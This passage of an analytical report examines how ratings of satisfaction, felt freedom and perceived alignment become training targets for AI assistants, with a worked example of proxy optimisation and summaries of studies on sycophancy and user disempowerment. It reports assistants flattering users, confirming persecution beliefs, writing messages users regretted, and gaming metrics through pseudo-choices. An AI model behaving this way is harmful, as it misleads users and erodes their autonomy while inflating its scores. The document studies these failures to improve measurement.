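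Another test would use people whose freedom differs much more than their wellbeing, such as those in the Australian study. If residents of group homes rated their choice much lower than people living independently did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with life, it would be hard to argue that the new item measures satisfaction. About 25 people in each group would be enough to detect a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. If no gap appeared, the result would be harder to interpret. The residents might be reporting their contentment, or they might feel as free as anybody else because they have never had a key to their own front door and don't miss it.

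## Reported freedom and other reported values as targets for AI systems

If a survey meant to measure freedom measures contentment instead, it misleads its readers but doesn't make the people who answered it any less free. The error matters more once a company adjusts a product to raise people's scores, because the product may then make them more content without giving them the freedom they needed.

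### How people's reports become targets

To build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, a company first trains a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, on a huge collection of writing. It then asks people which of two responses they prefer, over many pairs. It uses their choices to train a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a given response, and adjusts the assistant towards responses that score well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that companies now also use written principles and artificial examples, but that human feedback is still central.

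Votes also determine how finished models rank. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chatbot Arena compares models by pooling people's anonymous choices between pairs of responses. Both uses of ratings are established practice.

Companies also collect ratings during everyday use, such as the thumbs up or thumbs down that Claude's users can give. It is less clear how much these ratings influence the product, and Sharma and colleagues discuss training on them only as something that could create bad incentives. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers find out which ethical principles users prefer and build them in, partly because this should make users more satisfied.

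Researchers already use survey answers to judge whether a model fits a population. OpinionQA, a test published in 2023, compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of demographic groups in surveys. Any flaw in the survey therefore becomes part of the standard for judging the model. In China, for example, people seem to overstate their support for the Communist Party when researchers ask directly, so a model that reproduced those guarded answers would appear to fit better than one that reflected people's actual views.

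Training a system on a psychological scale is still only an idea, though not a new one. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, suggested giving users an existing questionnaire on autonomy, averaging their scores to measure how well a recommender system respects autonomy, and using human feedback to improve it. Human feedback did become central to training AI assistants, but companies mostly collected general preferences. Six years after Varshney, Hegemann and colleagues make a similar suggestion for their own scale and leave the testing to future work. They also cite a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, in which 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them.

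### Why optimisation makes a small flaw large

Suppose that a company wants its assistant to make people feel freer and measures success with a single item. The answers follow the earlier model of survey responses, with these values:

answer = 0.6 × felt freedom + 0.3 × satisfaction

This would be a very good survey question by most researchers' standards. If felt freedom and satisfaction vary equally from person to person and correlate at 0.5, the answers correlate with felt freedom at 0.94, ignoring random noise.

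Now suppose the company puts effort into raising the answers. Raising felt freedom by one unit takes 4 units of effort, because the assistant has to help someone find a better job or win a dispute with a landlord. Raising satisfaction by one unit takes only 1, because a few kind words may be enough. Each unit of effort therefore adds 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 to the answer through freedom and 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.30 through satisfaction. The company gets the best score by putting all its effort into satisfaction, even though the item is twice as sensitive to freedom.

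Survey researchers only have to worry about how strongly satisfaction affects the answers. When someone is trying to raise the answers, how easily they can increase satisfaction also matters. In the example, increasing freedom is the more efficient way to raise the answers only if a unit of freedom takes less than twice the resources of a unit of satisfaction.

Two other ways of raising the score are worse. The assistant might please people by making their decisions for them, so that each unit of satisfaction gained reduces felt freedom by 0.2 units. Or it might lead people to want less, for instance by agreeing that a dull job is good enough or never mentioning vacancies in other towns. Suppose this raises satisfaction by one unit for each half unit of effort. The table shows what 2 units of effort would achieve.

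| Where the effort goes | Felt freedom | Satisfaction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving people more freedom | +0.5 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Pleasing them | 0 | +2 | +0.60 |
| Pleasing them by deciding for them | −0.4 | +2 | +0.36 |
| Lowering what they want | 0 | +4 | +1.20 |

In the third row, people feel less free than before, but the score rises more than it would have if the company had made them freer.

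The last row assumes that felt freedom stays the same when people want less, but Elster's fox felt freer once it gave up on the grapes. So even if an item measured felt freedom perfectly, a company could score higher on it by lowering people's wants. To catch this, the company would have to measure people's options.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Training makes an assistant more likely to repeat whatever earned it high scores, and kind words can earn high scores sooner than helping someone find a new job can. The all-or-nothing result depends on the effort per unit staying constant. In practice, people tire of compliments, so each further unit of satisfaction takes more effort. Once another unit takes more than 2 units of effort, some effort will go to freedom.

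### What Claude's users approved of

The numbers in the example are invented, but there is evidence on whether real users reward an assistant for taking over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues (two of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The last two are close to a lack of autonomy. The definition leaves out option freedom, since a prisoner could count as empowered if he saw his situation clearly and acted on his own values.

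A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and grade this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades checked were within one level of those given by human graders, which is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of them, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Some users sent romantic messages written entirely by Claude,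 word for word, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers graded more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that had a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Approval was also above average when the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when a user had acted or judged against their own values. Users often expressed regret in those last cases, so ratings seem to reflect harm only when people notice it.

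These ratings don't prove that users liked being disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful response. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so it probably isn't just because people who talk about their relationships click thumbs up more readily than people whose code won't run.

They then tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering responses. They wrote 360 requests designed to provoke such responses, had Claude generate 32 responses to each, and picked the ones a standard preference model scored highest. This did not raise the rate of disempowering responses by much, which is better than the thumbs data would suggest. This may be because the company had trained the preference model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But the selection did not lower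 the rate by much either, and picking the best of 32 responses is mild optimisation compared with retraining an assistant on the preference model's scores.

### What flattery does, and how people rate it

Because researchers decide who gets which assistant, experiments can show effects on users that the thumbs data can't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had voted were in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

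In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about an invented conflict and then either a response that took the user's side or one that didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
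| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions on ratings alone would pick the one that left people surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile. It is easier to argue that this harmed them in the invented conflicts, where other people had judged the user to be wrong. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

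Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly flattering, and one to be strongly flattering, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

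In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people each used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they rated the flattering versions no better than the ordinary one. Which version people used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were.

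The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, people gave lower ratings to the assistant that disagreed with them more readily. The ordinary model in Naveed and Fain's study was already flattering and agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so more flattery may have had little room to raise ratings further. Rising costs would produce the same pattern in the example. However, each version had only about 50 users per study, enough to detect a fairly large difference but not a small one.

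General ratings may also fail to reveal flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of the 24 novices who solved problems with two chatbots couldn't tell the flattering one from the other, and they rated both highly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. By contrast, participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly flattering chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less flattering ones on a scale made to measure flattery, which is a very large difference. The two studies used different chatbots, and the second pair may have been easier to tell apart. Still, people can apparently report flattery when asked about it, even though it may not lower their opinion of the assistant.

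### How much choice people need to feel free

A company could train its AI on felt freedom instead of satisfaction ratings. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might help and how it could fail. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each video ended with the drone in trouble, and participants had seven seconds to choose its next action. The screen listed six actions, but for some participants the AI had greyed out all but one, two or four. It never greyed out an action that would save the drone.

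Participants who could select only one action saved more drones and decided faster, but they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. The gap in perceived autonomy grew over the session. Participants rated how restricted they were and whether they could decide independently, so this measure is closer to felt freedom than to autonomy in the sense of acting from motives one accepts. Motivation and satisfaction with the task didn't differ detectably between these participants and the others. This is good evidence that answers about freedom can change when answers about satisfaction don't, at least for a small, concrete task that people have just done.

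But whether people had two, four or six actions to choose from made no detectable difference to their perceived autonomy. In nine of the ten videos, only one action would save the drone, so in those videos the second option in the two-action group would crash it. Adding that useless option was apparently enough to make people feel more autonomous, much as adding the dreadful hospital made a menu look freer. A company that trained a system on this measure could get nearly all the gain in reported autonomy by adding one bad option to every recommendation. Faas and colleagues warn about such "pseudo-choices".

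### Perceived alignment and trust

The scale by Hegemann and colleagues measures how closely people think an AI system's values, goals and preferences match their own. They started with 1,429 items from existing questionnaires and narrowed them to 13 after ratings by experts and about 600 users. Eight items are about understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes", and five are about results, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted".

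People who trust a system may give it high marks for everything, so Hegemann and colleagues had 225 people complete questionnaires on alignment and trust. Overall trust correlated at 0.64 with the alignment items about results and at 0.60 with those about understanding. They also calculated the ratio of correlations between items on different scales to correlations between items on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means that the scales can't be told apart, and researchers often accept anything below 0.85 as evidence that they measure different things. The highest ratio was 0.76, between the alignment items about results and a trust subscale about reliability and competence.

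The scale passes, but with a lot of overlap. The ratio is roughly a correlation with measurement noise removed, so a value of 0.76 means the two share more than half their variation (0.76² = 0.58).

An experiment with 658 people doesn't settle the matter either. Participants saw either a self-driving car making a careful or risky turn, or a travel assistant planning a budget trip to London, England, or mistakenly to London, Ontario. The better version scored 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations higher on results and 0.2 to 0.5 higher on understanding. But an assistant that plans a trip to the wrong London is incompetent, and people would presumably trust it less too. A better test would use a competent assistant with the wrong priorities. Hegemann and colleagues describe such an assistant in their introduction. It knows its user's strict rules and politely refuses a student an extension that the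 user would have granted.

Hegemann and colleagues propose two ways to train AI systems on the scale. Users could fill in a six-item version after a conversation, or another AI model could read the conversation and answer for them. They warn that a system trained this way may learn to appear understanding. An assistant can seem to take someone's perspective just by saying the right things, and the evidence for the scale comes from systems that nobody had trained to score well on it. They therefore want developers to check the scale again after training and to combine it with measures that don't depend on users' impressions.

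### Better targets

One alternative is to ask people later, when they have had time to reflect. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time. Someone who loved a message when Claude wrote it might rate it very differently after sending it. But delay helps only if people find out what went wrong, and most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. Someone who has gradually come to want less might give an even better rating after a year. A longer wait also makes it harder for a company to know which conversation made the difference.

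Another approach is to find out what people value instead of asking how much they like a response. Carroll and colleagues did this with a choice experiment, in which people choose between versions of a product and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Because people have to give up one thing for another, even someone who would rate everything highly has to show what they care about most. The 829 participants came from the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Overall, they cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. Freedom and autonomy was one of the 11 principles but was not among the top three.

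The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. A company that wanted to follow their values would have little guidance. Choices between products also show what people want from a product, which may differ from what they want from life. For example, someone can choose the more private app without having a view on how far an assistant should influence their decisions.

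A company can also use several measures and keep one of them out of training. In the example, spending 2 units of effort on pleasing people raises the trained item by 0.6 but wouldn't raise their scores on a choice inventory, and that gap would reveal the problem. The held-out measure must have different weaknesses, because a second question that also picks up satisfaction would rise along with the first. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers discard every version of the assistant that does badly on the inventory, after enough rounds they may get one that does well on those particular questions and nothing else.

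Checks on what people can do are the hardest measures for an assistant to improve with kind words. They might test whether, after three months with an assistant, a user can name more jobs she could apply for, write a difficult message without help, or stop using the assistant without trouble. Naveed and Fain included a simple check of this kind when they had an AI model grade the final emails with no information about which assistant the writer had used. The emails were about equally good, although the accurate assistant ranked last on satisfaction. Like choice inventories, these checks depend on somebody's list of what counts and can't show how free a person feels, so they work best alongside people's reports.

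### Is it paternalism to look past the ratings?

Users could fairly object that this is paternalistic. A man who gives a thumbs up to an assistant that tells him what to do has said what he likes, and a company that trains the assistant to behave differently is putting its own idea of a good life above his. Berlin similarly distrusted positive liberty because rulers can claim to know what people's true selves want and use that claim to justify coercing them. There is little reason to trust a technology company more than a ruler to make that judgment.

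The evidence gives this objection some support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9% of the online discussions it covers included serious concerns about flattery, such as ChatGPT backing up harmful thoughts. But other users defended it. Some linked it to established principles of psychotherapy, and many used ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy. Sharma and colleagues also accept that high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and they don't treat deference as bad in itself. The monk, for example, chose to defer to his abbot about nearly everything.

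The best reply is that a company can ask the man a better question without overriding his answer. His thumbs up shows only that he liked the conversation, and a company that takes it to mean he wants an assistant to run his life is ignoring him too. The company could ask him, "Would you like the assistant to tell you what to do, or to help you work it out yourself?" and show him an example of each. If he still wants to be told, the company should respect that, even if his choice lowers its measure of empowerment.

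This reply has limits, because whoever writes the question can influence the answer. A company could keep rewording a question until users gave the answer it wanted. Publishing the questions, and saying beforehand what will follow from each answer, would make this harder.

Asking a better question also won't help with a user who believes that his family is spying on him and is grateful to the assistant for confirming it. He may sincerely say that he wants it to continue. An assistant that declines is going against his wishes, and it would be dishonest to describe that as asking a better question. The justification has to be that the assistant has no evidence that his family is spying on him. Declining for this reason is still a limited interference, because the company doesn't need to know his true values and he remains free to disagree.

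For ordinary flattery, a company can leave more of the decision to users. Naveed and Fain made the same model accurate or flattering just by changing its instructions, so a company could offer the tone as a setting. Some people would choose flattery, and their choice would be much better evidence of what they want than a thumbs up from someone who hadn't noticed the flattery.
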